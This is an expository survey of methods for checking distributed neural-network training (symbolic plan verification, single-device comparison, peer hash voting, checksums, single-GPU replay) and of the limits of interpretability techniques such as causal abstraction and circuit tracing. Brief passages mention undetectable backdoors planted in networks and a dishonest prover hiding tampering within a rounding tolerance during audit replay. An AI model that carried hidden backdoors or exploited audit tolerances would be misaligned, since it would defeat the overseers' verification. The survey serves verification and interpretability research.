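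In *TrainVerify*, Lu, Miao and colleagues (2025) searched the commit logs and issue lists of three software systems for distributed training. They found 26 bugs specific to parallelisation in Megatron-LM, 28 in DeepSpeed and 25 in nnScaler. These counts include only bugs that somebody eventually noticed. Most of the bugs in each system came from incorrectly transforming an operation when dividing it among accelerators. Developers and users of Megatron-LM needed months of discussion to pinpoint one bug that scaled the loss wrongly.

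### Comparing with a single-device run

Jiang and colleagues built TTrace on the assumption that programmers make fewer mistakes in a program for one device than in a distributed version of it, so the single-device program is the reference implementation. The nodes are the model's modules, such as an attention block or a linear layer. TTrace compares the tensors that enter and leave each module between the two programs during one training step.

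TTrace has to match each tensor in one run with its counterpart in the other. It gives every tensor an identifier made from the step number, the position in the batch, the kind of tensor and the name of the module. Under pipeline parallelism, each accelerator numbers its own layers from zero, so TTrace first converts these numbers to positions in the whole model. The user specifies the dimensions along which the framework splits each tensor. TTrace then joins the pieces into a full tensor and checks that none overlap and none are missing.

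TTrace also uses the identifiers to give both runs identical inputs. It hashes a tensor's identifier and seeds a random-number generator with the hash, so each run generates the same full tensor independently. Each accelerator in the distributed run keeps only its own slice.

The measure of disagreement is the relative error of the whole tensor, ‖A − B‖ / ‖A‖, where A is the reference tensor, B is the reassembled one, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. If the reference gives (3, 0) and the distributed run gives (3, 1), the relative error is 1/3. Some disagreement is normal because the distributed run adds numbers in a different order, and the resulting rounding differences accumulate from layer to layer. To estimate how much to expect, TTrace runs the reference a second time with the inputs randomly disturbed by about one rounding error. It bases each module's tolerance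 on the gap between the two reference runs at that module.

Jiang and colleagues plot the errors that two of the bugs caused. These errors were around a hundred times the rounding unit of the 16-bit number format, while the errors in a correct distributed run stayed near the rounding unit. Their supporting theory assumes that layers barely amplify small disturbances. They prove this for transformers, the usual architecture of language models, but only at the start of training.

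A mismatch alone doesn't locate the error, because an error in one module changes the inputs of all the later ones. To locate it, TTrace can overwrite each module's input with a newly generated tensor, the same one in both runs. In the three-node network, C would then receive the same two numbers in both runs whatever A and B had sent, so if only B were faulty, B's output would still differ from the reference but C's would not. The embedding bug's error was large in the first few layers but shrank as it passed through correct ones, which is another reason to look inside the model.

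Jiang and colleagues reproduced 11 known bugs from Megatron-LM and a companion library, TransformerEngine, and TTrace detected all of them. When they ran it on many combinations of parallelism in the latest releases, it found three more, which NVIDIA, the developer of both libraries, confirmed. Eight of the 14 bugs were wrong computations, four used the wrong communication pattern or group, and two left out a necessary synchronisation. TTrace took 54 seconds to find the embedding bug, whereas training the reference until the loss curves separated took 6 hours and 40 minutes.

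The reference has to fit on one device, so engineers test a smaller version of their model. Jiang and colleagues suggest moving part of a larger reference into the host computer's memory, or letting it use an already-tested form of parallelism. Neither remedy helps if the reference contains the same mistake as the distributed program, as with the mistyped plus sign in node C. A passing result also applies only to the model and configuration the engineers tested, and a test of a single step cannot detect a chip that starts failing in the third week of training.

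### Proving the plan before the run

Lu and colleagues doubt that comparing numbers is enough. They argue that rounding noise makes real errors hard to recognise and that a small test can miss bugs that appear only at full scale. TTrace's perturbed reference run addresses the first objection but not the second. Lu and colleagues' tool, TrainVerify, compares formulas instead of numbers, before training starts.

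TrainVerify takes two graphs of operations. One is the logical model, written as if for a single device of unlimited power. The other is the execution plan, which contains every operation that each accelerator will perform in one training step, including the backward pass, the weight update and the communication. TrainVerify replaces the numbers in both graphs with symbols for arbitrary real numbers, so each output becomes an algebraic expression. The plan is correct if every tensor in the logical model equals its counterparts in the plan for all inputs. Depending on how the plan divides the tensor, these counterparts may be slices to join, partial sums to add or identical copies.

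In the logical model of the three-node network, C outputs A + 5·B. In a plan for two accelerators, the first computes r₁ = A, the second computes r₂ = 5·B, and an all-reduce gives both of them the sum r₁ + r₂. TrainVerify checks the plan with Z3, a solver that searches for values satisfying a set of formulas or proves that there are none. Here Z3 searches for values of A and B for which r₁ + r₂ differs from A + 5·B. It finds that none exist, so this part of the plan is correct. If the plan omits the all-reduce, the first accelerator outputs only A, and Z3 can return a counterexample such as A = 3, B = 1. An engineer who ran the faulty plan on the inputs (1, 2) and looked only at the first accelerator would have missed the mistake, because those inputs give A = 3 and B = 0, so A alone equals the correct output.

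For a whole language model, the expressions become so long that the solver fails or runs out of memory. TrainVerify therefore cuts both graphs into stages at tensors where the training framework has recorded how the logical tensor corresponds to its parts. Within each stage, it assumes that the inputs agree and proves that the outputs do. Separate processes check the stages in parallel. If every stage passes, the results together prove the whole training step correct, much as a run is correct if each of its nodes conforms to its specification.

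A single stage can still contain millions of variables, so TrainVerify also shrinks the tensors. This works because most operations repeat one formula many times. In a matrix product, for instance, every entry is c_ij = Σ_k a_ik·b_kj, applied to different entries of the inputs. Lu and colleagues write such an operation as

y[i] = θ(x[τ(i)])

where θ is the repeated formula and τ is the rule that selects the input entries for output position i. Suppose the solver shows that the logical and parallel versions agree, for all inputs, at every position whose coordinates are all 0 or 1. Agreement at the origin means that the two formulas are the same, apart from a possible reordering of their inputs. The rule τ is affine, which means that one step along a dimension always shifts the selected entries by the same amount, so its values at 0 and 1 determine it everywhere. The two versions must then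 agree at every position of the full-size tensor.

For operations that combine all the elements of a tensor, such as a sum, agreement on two elements extends to any number by induction. When TrainVerify shrinks a dimension that an operation sums over, it therefore keeps at least two elements, since one element would leave no addition to check. Because the tensors are shrunk, the checking time hardly depends on their original size, although it grows with the number of layers and the degree of parallelism.

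Lu and colleagues used one server with 32 processor cores and 1.34 TB of memory to verify plans for the Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 families of language models.

| Model (billions of weights) | Layers | Accelerators in the plan | Verification time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (8) | 32 | 512 | 0.2 hours |
| Llama 3 (70) | 80 | 512 | 2.4 hours |
| Llama 3 (405) | 126 | 8,192 | 8.0 hours |
| DeepSeek-V3 (16) | 27 | 128 | 0.4 hours |
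| DeepSeek-V3 (236) | 60 | 512 | 2.4 hours |
| DeepSeek-V3 (671) | 61 | 2,048 | 9.0 hours |

They also recreated 14 real bugs from the three training systems by altering nnScaler or the plans it generates. TrainVerify rejected all 14 plans, each within a minute, and exposed new faults in nnScaler. In one, the plan split a text among accelerators without splitting the table of position codes to match, so each accelerator encoded its piece as if it were the start of the text.

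The proof applies to exact arithmetic in the plan, so it does not cover errors that arise when machines carry out the plan, including those from rounding, defective chips, memory buffers, communication libraries and kernels (the low-level programs that perform each operation on the chip). It also assumes the logical model is correct. nnScaler produces both graphs, so a mistake in how it reads the model's code could appear in both and go undetected. nnScaler also leaves the distributed code for the gradient norm, a measure of the size of the gradients, out of its graph. Lu and colleagues insert their own equivalent, so the proof covers that substitute instead of the code that will run. Engineers who use Megatron-LM cannot apply TrainVerify directly, because Megatron-LM expresses its parallelism in ordinary code instead of a graph.

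### Using peers as the reference

Engineers need a check that runs during training to catch a chip that fails partway through. Large jobs already contain a suitable reference, because data parallelism gives many accelerators the same part of the model. Wang's tool, SCOUT, compares these accelerators with one another. A node here is one accelerator with the process that drives it, and its peers are the accelerators that hold the same layers, tensor slices and experts. In a published configuration of Llama 3 405B on 16,384 GPUs, each group of peers has 128 members.

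Peers normally produce different outputs because they receive different data. SCOUT removes that difference by running a *replay recipe* between training steps. The recipe for an ordinary layer is as follows.

1. SCOUT takes the layer's input from one accelerator and sends it to all the peers, along with the state of the random-number generators.
2. Each peer runs the layer forward and backward on copies of the data, in a mode that makes the arithmetic repeatable.
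3. Each peer reduces every resulting tensor to a 64-bit hash, and the peers exchange hashes.
4. If more than half of the hashes agree, SCOUT reports every accelerator whose hash differs. If there is no such majority, it reports a disagreement without naming a culprit.
5. Each peer restores its own random-number state, and training continues.

Every peer must receive the same input, but that input doesn't have to be correct. Two peers are enough to detect a fault, but telling which one is faulty takes at least three. SCOUT can also replay the input at a tenth and at ten times its size, because defective GPUs sometimes fail only on particular values. Similarly, Wang runs the test inside the live job because a health test on an idle machine may lack the heat, memory pressure or workload that triggered the fault.

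Mixture-of-experts models need additional recipes. The number of tokens an expert receives changes from step to step, and a fault may appear only at some token counts. Trying thousands of token counts during training would take too long, so SCOUT profiles them beforehand and records how often each one exercises each path through the kernel. A token count that uses one path 10 times and another once can stand in for one that uses the same paths 6 times and once. In one of Wang's measurements, 16 token counts covered all 3,457.

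Replaying one of N similar layers takes about 1/N as long as a training step. If SCOUT replays V versions of the input once every I steps, the extra time is about V/(I·N) of the training time. For three versions every 20 steps in a 50-layer model, that is 3/(20 × 50) = 0.3%. Wang calculated this figure but did not measure the slowdown of an actual job.

The detection tests were also small. Wang used software to inject faults on at most 16 GPUs. SCOUT identified the right accelerator in all 344 tests with corrupted numbers, including 64 in which the corruption was almost invisible, and raised no alarms in 30 fault-free runs. Because the corruption was present during the replay, these results mainly confirm that the comparison works. They don't show how often a real defect would reappear during a replay.

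In three further tests with training jobs, SCOUT also kept the corrupted state out of the checkpoint used for recovery. A checkpoint file can be intact and still contain corrupted weights, so for models with experts, SCOUT accepts a checkpoint only if a full cycle of recipes passes before the save and another passes after it. The second cycle is needed because a chip may start to fail just after the recipe that would have exposed it.

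Voting cannot detect a fault that all the peers share. If every accelerator uses the same faulty library, all the hashes agree. Wang cites a production report in which one or two machines are typically faulty in a job with 9,600 GPUs. That supports assuming a healthy majority for broken hardware, but not for shared software. SCOUT also misses faults that happen only once, because its replay tests whether a chip computes correctly now, while conformance concerns the messages the chip actually sent. If a stray bit flip corrupts one message, a later replay of the same layer comes out clean, whereas a message log would have kept the corrupted value.

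### Checking a result by its sums

Matrix multiplication, which makes up most of the work in a neural network, allows a cheap test of the actual result without a second machine. Take

A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]] and B = [[5, 6], [7, 8]], so that AB = [[19, 22], [43, 50]].

The column sums of A are (4, 6). Multiplying them by B gives (4·5 + 6·7, 4·6 + 6·8) = (62, 72). The column sums of AB must be the same, and they are, since 19 + 43 = 62 and 22 + 50 = 72. If a chip returns 51 instead of 50, the second sum is 73 and the test fails.

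The same test on rows shows which row contains the error. Multiplying A by the row sums of B, (11, 15), gives (41, 93), but the second row of the faulty result adds up to 94. The error is therefore in the second row and second column, and since both sums are 1 too high, the correct entry is 50. For matrices with n rows and columns, ordinary multiplication takes n³ individual multiplications, while the column test takes only n².

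Huang and Abraham introduced checks of this kind for matrix arithmetic in 1984, under the name algorithm-based fault tolerance. *CodeNet* (Dutta, Bai and colleagues, 2019) extended the idea to neural network training, which raises two difficulties. First, nonlinear functions do not preserve sums. For example, ReLU(1) + ReLU(−2) is 1, but ReLU(1 − 2) is 0. CodeNet therefore protects the matrix operations of each layer separately. Second, the weights change at every step, and recomputing their checksums from scratch would take as much computation as the matrix-vector multiplication that the checksums protect. CodeNet instead updates the checksums along with the weights, using only the vectors that determine the update.

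In the CodeNet experiment, a small network learned to recognise handwritten digits on machines with artificial errors, each with a probability of 0.0003. CodeNet finished 2,000 steps on 38 machines in 2,322 seconds. A system that ran everything twice needed 40 machines and 14,140 seconds to reach the same accuracy, because it returned to the last checkpoint after each mismatch, while CodeNet could usually correct the error and continue. Without any protection, accuracy was very poor. The experiment is weak evidence about today's large accelerators and their real error rates, but it shows that a checksum can save more time than it takes when errors are frequent.

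Errors that cancel can escape a checksum. If 22 and 50 become 23 and 49, the column still adds up to 72, although the row sums reveal the change. A checksum also cannot detect that a chip has correctly multiplied the wrong matrices, and many framework bugs have this effect. In floating-point arithmetic, the two sums agree only up to rounding, so this test also needs a tolerance.

### Replaying one suspected accelerator

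Once a check has pointed to an accelerator, an engineer may still need to find out what went wrong there, and a partial message log helps with this. *A Distributed View from a Single GPU* (Wang, Zhang and Liu, 2026) presents RankLens, which runs one accelerator's share of a distributed job on a single GPU. RankLens reports to the training program the original number of accelerators, their groups and the program's place among them, so the program runs as it would in the full job. The program does its own computation, but RankLens skips each exchange of data with other accelerators and can supply the result recorded in the original run.

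The amount of recording depends on the question. RankLens needs only a description of each operation to check the order of communication. It also needs recorded or estimated durations to study delays, and the contents of selected messages to trace a wrong number. The engineer can then pause the program in an ordinary debugger and follow a suspicious tensor through the computation. In tests on jobs configured for 8 to 64 GPUs, the communication structure matched the original completely, and the timing error stayed below 5%.

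However, the recorded messages don't change, so RankLens still supplies the other accelerators' old replies even when an engineer's bug fix would have changed them. Running the program on a healthy GPU also won't reproduce a defect in the original chip, so RankLens is better suited to errors that arrive in messages or come from the code than to hardware errors.

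## The case that a complete record is not an explanation

An auditor or engineer who replays a node checks it against a rule fixed in advance. In a trained network, people write only part of that rule. A designer may decide that B computes ReLU(w1·x1 + w2·x2) and sends the result to C, but training sets w1 = 2 and w2 = −1. The node-level specification is therefore mostly learned weights, and nobody chose them individually or recorded what each one is for.

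As long as the hardware and software work, everything the network does conforms to this specification, including behavior nobody wanted. Suppose the users of the three-node network expect it to add its inputs, and complain that (2, 1) gives 18. A replay confirms that A sent 3, B sent 3 and C computed 3 + 5·3 = 18, which is correct for these weights. Likewise, when a language model states a falsehood, every matrix multiplication behind the answer can be correct to the last bit. A designer who mistyped a plus sign can compare the rule with what was intended and fix it, but nobody intended a particular value for w2, so there is nothing to compare −1 with. The developer can train the network further, but the new weights will be unexplained too.

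Developers also specify how the network as a whole should behave, for example by listing requests it should refuse. Replaying nodes cannot test this specification because it does not describe individual nodes. Somebody first has to work out which operations inside the network produce an unwanted answer, and under what conditions. Theoretical results on undetectable backdoors suggest that this is sometimes infeasible, because a trainer can plant behaviour in certain networks that nobody with realistic computing power could find, even with all the weights.

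A good explanation would also be much shorter than the record. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) gives the example of a simulated linear network of 5,000 neurons whose connections confine its activity to six dimensions. A full log holds 5,000 values per time step, but six numbers and a rule for how they change would describe the same activity.

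### A chip recorded in full

The best-known test of whether complete data leads to an explanation used a computer chip. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) studied the MOS 6502, the processor of the Apple I and the Commodore 64, as if it were a brain. Another team had already dissolved the casing of several chips in acid, photographed the silicon and traced the connections between its 3,510 transistors. The resulting simulator gives the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, roughly 1.5 GB of data per second. If each transistor is treated as a node, the simulator provides a runnable specification and a complete message log, and every node conforms to the specification. Engineers also know how the chip works at every level, from its instruction cycle to its logic gates, so Jonas and Kording could check whether an analysis was correct.

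Jonas and Kording simulated ten seconds each of three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and applied standard methods from neuroscience. One was the lesion study, in which a researcher disables part of a system and sees what stops working. They forced each transistor in turn to stay on and checked whether the game still drew its first frame. Of the transistors, 1,560 were necessary for all three games, 200 for only two, and 186 for only one. Calling some of these 186 "Donkey Kong transistors" would be misleading, because each belongs to a general-purpose part, such as an adder, and a game fails if it happens to depend on that part while starting up.

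The same mistake is possible with three nodes. Silencing B changes nothing on the inputs (1, 2), because B sends 0 anyway, but it changes the output from 18 to 3 on (2, 1). Someone who tested only these two inputs might call B "the (2, 1) node", although its rule isn't specific to that pair.

The correlation analyses were also misleading. Jonas and Kording treated each switch from off to on as a nerve impulse and compared its frequency with the brightness of the last pixel on the screen. A few transistors seemed strongly tuned to brightness, but none of the five shown in the paper has a direct role in setting it. The tuning probably came from differences between stages of the game. In a sample of 64 transistors, most pairs were almost uncorrelated, yet a model that treated the transistors as independent was bad at predicting how many would switch together. Neuroscientists find the same pattern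 in real neurons and often take it as a clue to how the neurons interact. On the chip, the pattern arose from very simple interactions and did not reveal what the transistors were computing.

Jonas and Kording also tried Granger causality, which tests whether past activity in one region improves predictions of another region's future activity. The test correctly showed that the registers influence the accumulator, the register that holds results of arithmetic. But it also indicated communication between two parts of the instruction decoder that work independently, and in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers. Finally, they compressed the activity of all the transistors into six signals. Some closely followed the chip's clock, and another followed the signal for reading and writing memory. These findings were true, but they don't help anyone work out how the chip carries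 out an instruction.

### Replies to the microprocessor study

Jonas and Kording raised several objections to their own study. They pointed out that a brain is not a processor, that they had used classic methods in a deliberately naive way, and that they had recorded only the start of three games. They thought the lesions would have been far more informative if they could have made the chip repeat a single arithmetic operation. They also thought that someone who already knew processors contain adders could have searched for them.

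*From Action to Cognition* defends lesion studies in general. It argues that their main use is to divide cognition into functional parts, by showing which abilities can fail separately, rather than to locate those parts. On this view, looking for a Donkey Kong transistor misuses the method.

The size of the disabled part matters too. In *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, an earlier parable that Jonas and Kording cite, a neuropsychologist examines a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows. She finds that all those with a faulty picture have a damaged video card, and correctly concludes that the video card is necessary for the picture. Jonas and Kording agree that disabling a whole graphics chip might separate functions in this way, though they would not call the result understanding. In a trained network, nobody knows beforehand which groups of nodes, if any, have a single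 job like the video card's.

Researchers in other fields have taken the warning seriously. *A dynamical perspective*, a review of research on single cells, compares the chip to gene regulation, where biologists have rich data but often lack a satisfying explanation of the mechanism. But the chip study shows only that certain methods fail even with complete data. An engineer who thinks a group of transistors is an adder can still test this on the same simulator.

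### Replacing a message and replaying the rest

With a full log and a runnable specification, a researcher can replace one message, replay everything that depends on it and compare the result with the original run. On the inputs (1, 2), replacing A's 3 with 0 changes C's output from 3 to 0, and replacing B's 0 with 1 instead changes it to 8. The log alone contains only the messages 3 and 0 and the output 3, which fit both "C repeats whatever A sends" and "C computes A + 5·B", but the second replacement rules out the simpler account.

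This kind of replay has to rerun every node downstream of the change. RankLens could not do this for a whole cluster because it keeps supplying the other accelerators' old replies. The researcher also needs to replay the run once without any change. If that replay does not reproduce the logged output, some of the difference seen in the altered replay may be ordinary variation between runs.

Philosophers and cognitive scientists have long imagined having such access to a brain. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) points out that researchers already have it for artificial networks, limited only by available computing power. Experiments of this kind are now routine. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) gives a short history of the method, including a 2020 study that used it to trace gender bias through the layers of a language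 model, and later techniques such as *activation patching*, which replaces an internal value with one from another run.

But forcing a transistor to stay on is also an intervention, and it produced the Donkey Kong transistors. An intervention tests an explanation only if the explanation predicts what the intervention will do. *Causal abstraction* turns this requirement into a definition. Let L be the network and H a simpler algorithm that supposedly describes it. A map τ translates states of the network into states of the algorithm, and a map ω translates interventions on one into interventions on the other. The description is correct if

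τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

for every permitted intervention i, where L_i is the network after the intervention and Run gives the final values of all its variables. In words, changing the network, running it and translating the result must give the same answer as making the corresponding change in the algorithm and running that. The version that researchers usually apply to networks also assigns each variable of the algorithm its own separate group of nodes.

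The usual way to check this is the *interchange test*:

1. Run the network on one input, the source, and save the value of the nodes that supposedly hold a variable of the algorithm.
2. Run the network on another input, the base, but replace the value of those nodes with the saved one.
3. Make the same exchange in the algorithm.
4. Compare the two outputs.

The share of input pairs on which the outputs agree is the *interchange intervention accuracy*.

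For example, the three-node network follows one of two formulas for positive inputs, which suggests describing it as a switch. A variable T is 0 when the formula x1 + x2 applies and 1 when 11·x1 − 4·x2 applies. B is the obvious place to look for T because it is active only in the second case.

With (2, 1) as the base and (1, 2) as the source, the algorithm receives T = 0 and outputs 2 + 1 = 3. The network receives B = 0 and also outputs 3. With the roles reversed, the algorithm receives T = 1 and outputs 11 − 8 = 3, but the network receives B = 3 and outputs 3 + 15 = 18. The description fails because B carries an amount, while T only records yes or no. Comparing ordinary outputs would never have revealed the mismatch.

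Geiger and colleagues apply the idea to a task from animal psychology. The subject sees two pairs of objects and has to judge whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both contain matching objects or both contain different ones. A natural algorithm compares the objects in each pair and then compares the two answers. In a small network they describe, two nodes compute ReLU(p − q) and ReLU(q − p) for the first pair (p, q). These values are equal exactly when p = q, so together the two nodes hold the algorithm's first answer.

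In a network trained on the task, an earlier study found no group of neurons that worked this way. It did find the variables after rotating the space of activations, which means reading weighted combinations of neurons instead of single ones. Researchers call the translation from activations to variables an *alignment map*. The standard method, *distributed alignment search*, learns the map by adjusting it until the interchange test succeeds as often as possible. Because the search selects for passing the test, it may find a map that passes even when the explanation is false.

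### Many explanations for the same network

If the test worked as hoped, only one explanation would pass it. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) checked this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and had learned XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They searched for explanations in two ways.

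The first method was to find *circuits*, parts of the network that compute XOR correctly when everything else is removed, and then interpret each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate. This produced 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or about 45,500 explanations. The second method was to start from an algorithm and look for neurons that pass the interchange test. This search covered only two algorithms, and both passed perfectly, with a total of 159 different mappings.

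Larger networks had more explanations. Among networks with at least one valid explanation, the median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, and the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but the decline was no longer significant beyond four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

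The totals exaggerate the disagreement somewhat. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they name different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. Since there were only two algorithms, many of the 159 mappings must differ only in placement. Even so, the two algorithms have different intermediate steps, and both passed. More recording would not resolve the disagreement, because the experimenters already had every weight and could compute every activation.

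Méloux and colleagues suggest that someone who only wants to predict or control a network may be content with any explanation that allows it, much as physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different entities but make the same predictions. This is a good answer for XOR, because anyone can check all four inputs. It is weaker for a language model, because two explanations that agree on every test so far may disagree about an untried input. Méloux and colleagues also suggest stricter criteria, such as requiring an explanation to account for the parts of the network that it leaves out. In their experiments, choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate. They acknowledge that large models might not have this problem, but think somebody would need to demonstrate that.

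### Matching any algorithm to any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, reached a more general conclusion, and by proof. If the alignment map may be any reversible function, then any algorithm for a task passes the interchange test perfectly on any network that meets five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
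- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, some activations lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the steps of the algorithm.
- The network performs the task correctly.

Roughly, the proof works because the activations still identify the input, and for any output the algorithm requires, some set of activations produces it. A sufficiently complicated map can connect the activations that identify the input to those that produce the required output. The map then carries out the algorithm's computation, so passing the test gives no information about how the network does that computation.

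The theorem shows only that such a map exists, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to learn one. They used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which a model should complete with "Juana". The algorithm has one internal variable, the order in which the two names appear. The models had between 31 million and 410 million weights, and only the two largest sizes had learned the task. But with a flexible map, the algorithm aligned perfectly with untrained models of every size, whose weights were still random. On the task with two pairs of objects, an untrained network reached over 80% alignment. The untrained networks could not do the tasks, so they could not have been running the algorithms.

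One reply is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations. In the experiment with names, a linear map came close to perfect accuracy only when the largest model was fully trained, as one would hope. But this restriction assumes that networks store information linearly, which the test cannot establish. Geiger and colleagues knew of no variable proven to have a nonlinear form in a large pretrained language model, though they cite small networks that store sequences nonlinearly.

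Another reply is to test the map on new kinds of input. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for learning and testing, the accuracy of the flexible map collapsed. This test is a useful safeguard, but the new inputs have to differ in the right way, since the same maps had done well on new sentences with familiar names.

### False explanations from linear maps

A follow-up, *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026), casts doubt on the linear restriction as well. It describes how a linear map can join two unrelated parts of a network and make them look like one mechanism. Adding a fourth node, D, to the three-node network can illustrate this. D holds 1 if x1 is greater than x2 and −1 otherwise. It sends its value to no other node, so it cannot affect the output.

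Suppose a linear map reads the sum A + D and the difference A − D instead of A and D. On the base input (1, 2), A is 3 and D is −1, so the sum is 2 and the difference is 4. On the source input (2, 1), A is 3 and D is 1, so the sum is 4. The interchange test puts the source's sum into the base run and leaves the difference unchanged. Solving for the nodes gives A = (4 + 4)/2 = 4 and D = 0. C's output rises from 3 to 4 because the map has used the information in D to change A. A researcher might wrongly conclude that the network checks whether x1 is greater than x2 and adds 1 if so.

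This works neatly here because A is 3 in both runs. More generally, Sutter and colleagues prove that a suitable linear map exists if one direction in the activations separates the inputs into two tight, well-spaced groups and another direction controls the output. The two directions can be unrelated. They also prove a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions.

They then looked for such false features in real models. In Pythia-1b, a language model with about a billion weights, they found a feature for an invented grammar rule that gives masculine subjects singular verbs and feminine subjects plural ones. The map was a rotation followed by a linear adjustment of just two coordinates. No competent model follows this rule, but replacing the feature strongly shifted the model's verbs as if the model were following it.

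Nobody would seriously propose that rule, so their second case is more worrying. People who add 27 and 64 carry a one from the units to the tens, and an existing benchmark includes the hypothesis that language models may do the same. In Llama 3.1 8B, they could not find the carry using rotations, but they could using the slightly richer map. Replacing the supposed carry value for 27 + 64 with the value from 18 + 11, where nothing is carried, should change the model's answer from 91 to 81.

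When Sutter and colleagues removed the two dimensions that contained this feature, the model's accuracy at addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing two random dimensions left it at about 99.1%. The model therefore hardly needs the feature to add, although the feature can change its answers. This test is strong evidence but not proof, since language models can sometimes compensate for a missing part. Sutter and colleagues could also use the feature to shift answers by amounts other than ten, which a real carry would not do.

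*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) proposes a definition of a faithful explanation that would exclude some of these cases. Under this definition, an explanation must predict the effects of interventions within a stated tolerance, and the interventions may only create states that the model's training has prepared it for. The definition would not exclude the example with D, where the intervention sets A to 4 and leaves B at 0, because the inputs (1, 3) produce those values in an ordinary run.

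### Networks compiled from a known program

For some networks, the explanation exists before the weights do. *Tracr* (2023) presents a compiler that turns human-readable code into the weights of a transformer. If somebody compiles "compare the two pairs, then compare the answers", each weight has a purpose that follows from the program. A replay in which every node conforms then shows that the network ran the program, provided the compiler works properly. A compiled network's log contains the same kinds of message as a trained network's, so the extra knowledge comes from the person who wrote the program. Similarly, engineers understand the 6502 from its design, not from recordings of its transistors.

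Researchers can therefore test an interpretability method by applying it to a compiled network and checking whether it recovers the program. Jonas and Kording used their chip in the same way. *Tracr* also suggests replacing a component of a trained network with a compiled one to measure how well people understand that component. Jonas and Kording mention a similar standard for brains, by which scientists understand a region once they can replace it with a synthetic part.

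Success on compiled networks does not guarantee success on trained ones, because compiled transformers are less efficient and less realistic. *Tracr* calls it unlikely that anyone will ever compile a full language model, so for the networks that most need explaining, researchers still have to find the program after training.

### Circuit tracing

The most ambitious attempts to do this for language models use *circuit tracing*. As *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) describes it, researchers first build a replacement model that imitates parts of the original using many features. Only a few features are active at a time, and they are meant to be easier to interpret than neurons. For a given prompt, the method then draws a graph from the prompt's words through the active features to the possible next words. Each arrow is weighted by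 how much one feature contributes to another.

*ADAG* (2026) automates more of the process. It traces circuits through the model's own neurons instead of a replacement model's features. It scores each neuron's contribution to the most likely next words, discards neurons that score below a threshold, sorts the rest into groups, and generates a plain-language description of each group.

An explanation produced this way can be wrong because the graph misrepresents the model or because the description misrepresents the graph. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026) measures the second kind of error by checking automatically written explanations against the data from the analyses they describe. For three methods that score the influence of each input word, the check confirmed 59 of 68 claims, 56 of 61 and 66 of 75. Explanations of circuit traces got perfect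 scores on the benchmark prompts, but those scores show only that the text agrees with the graph, which may still misrepresent the model.

*DifFRACT* (2026) tests each graph against the original model, the image generator FLUX.1 [schnell]. It selects the 30 features with the largest predicted influence on other features, switches them off one at a time in the original model, and measures how much the others change. It then calculates the correlation between the predicted influences and the measured changes. Testing in the replacement model would be less informative, because a graph can match the replacement and still make wrong predictions about the original. The test covered 86 graphs from the paper's case studies, which are not a random sample.

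Even an accurate graph describes how the model processes only one prompt, and it contains only the features that were active on that prompt. For the three-node network on the inputs (1, 2), the graph would show A sending 3 to C and would leave out B.

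## Whether replay can reproduce the numbers bit for bit

Replay would be easier for auditors, engineers and researchers to use if an honest replay gave exactly the numbers in the log. PeerReview's comparison of hashes depends on exact reproduction, which would also make the effect of replacing a message easier to measure. But accelerators often give slightly different numbers when they run the same network on the same input, so a mismatch doesn't prove that anybody cheated. An auditor could accept small differences, but then a dishonest prover could hide something within the margin.

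### Why the order of addition matters

Neural networks mostly use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits. Suppose a machine keeps four decimal digits. It computes (1000 + 0.4) + 0.4 as 1000, because each addition gives 1000.4, which rounds to 1000. It computes 1000 + (0.4 + 0.4) as 1001, because 1000.8 rounds to 1001. Floating-point addition is therefore not *associative*, meaning that the result can depend on how the machine groups the numbers.

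Accelerators use binary digits, but the effect is the same. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) describes a program that shuffled eight numbers 10,000 times and added them up after each shuffle. The exact sum is zero, but the program produced 102 different totals. In a language model, every entry of a matrix product is a long sum, which the kernel may divide among many processor cores. A difference in the last digit passes from layer to layer and can eventually change a word of the output.

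### Racing additions and changing batches

One reason the order of addition can vary is *atomic addition*, in which many cores add their partial results to the same place in memory as soon as each is ready. The hardware ensures that no contribution is lost, but the order depends on which core finishes first. The same program with the same inputs can therefore give different bits on each run, which is true non-determinism. An exact replay would need a record of that order, which ordinary logs don't contain.

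The other reason is that a kernel's order of addition may depend on the batch size, the number of requests that a server processes together. Suppose the kernel must add 1000, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4 for each request. A large batch keeps every core busy, so one core adds all four numbers from left to right and gets 1000. A small batch would leave some cores idle, so the kernel splits the sum between two. The first core rounds 1000.4 to 1000, the second gets 0.8, and the total rounds to 1001. This kernel is deterministic, since each batch size always gives the same result, but it lacks *batch invariance*, because a request's result depends on how many others the server processes with it.

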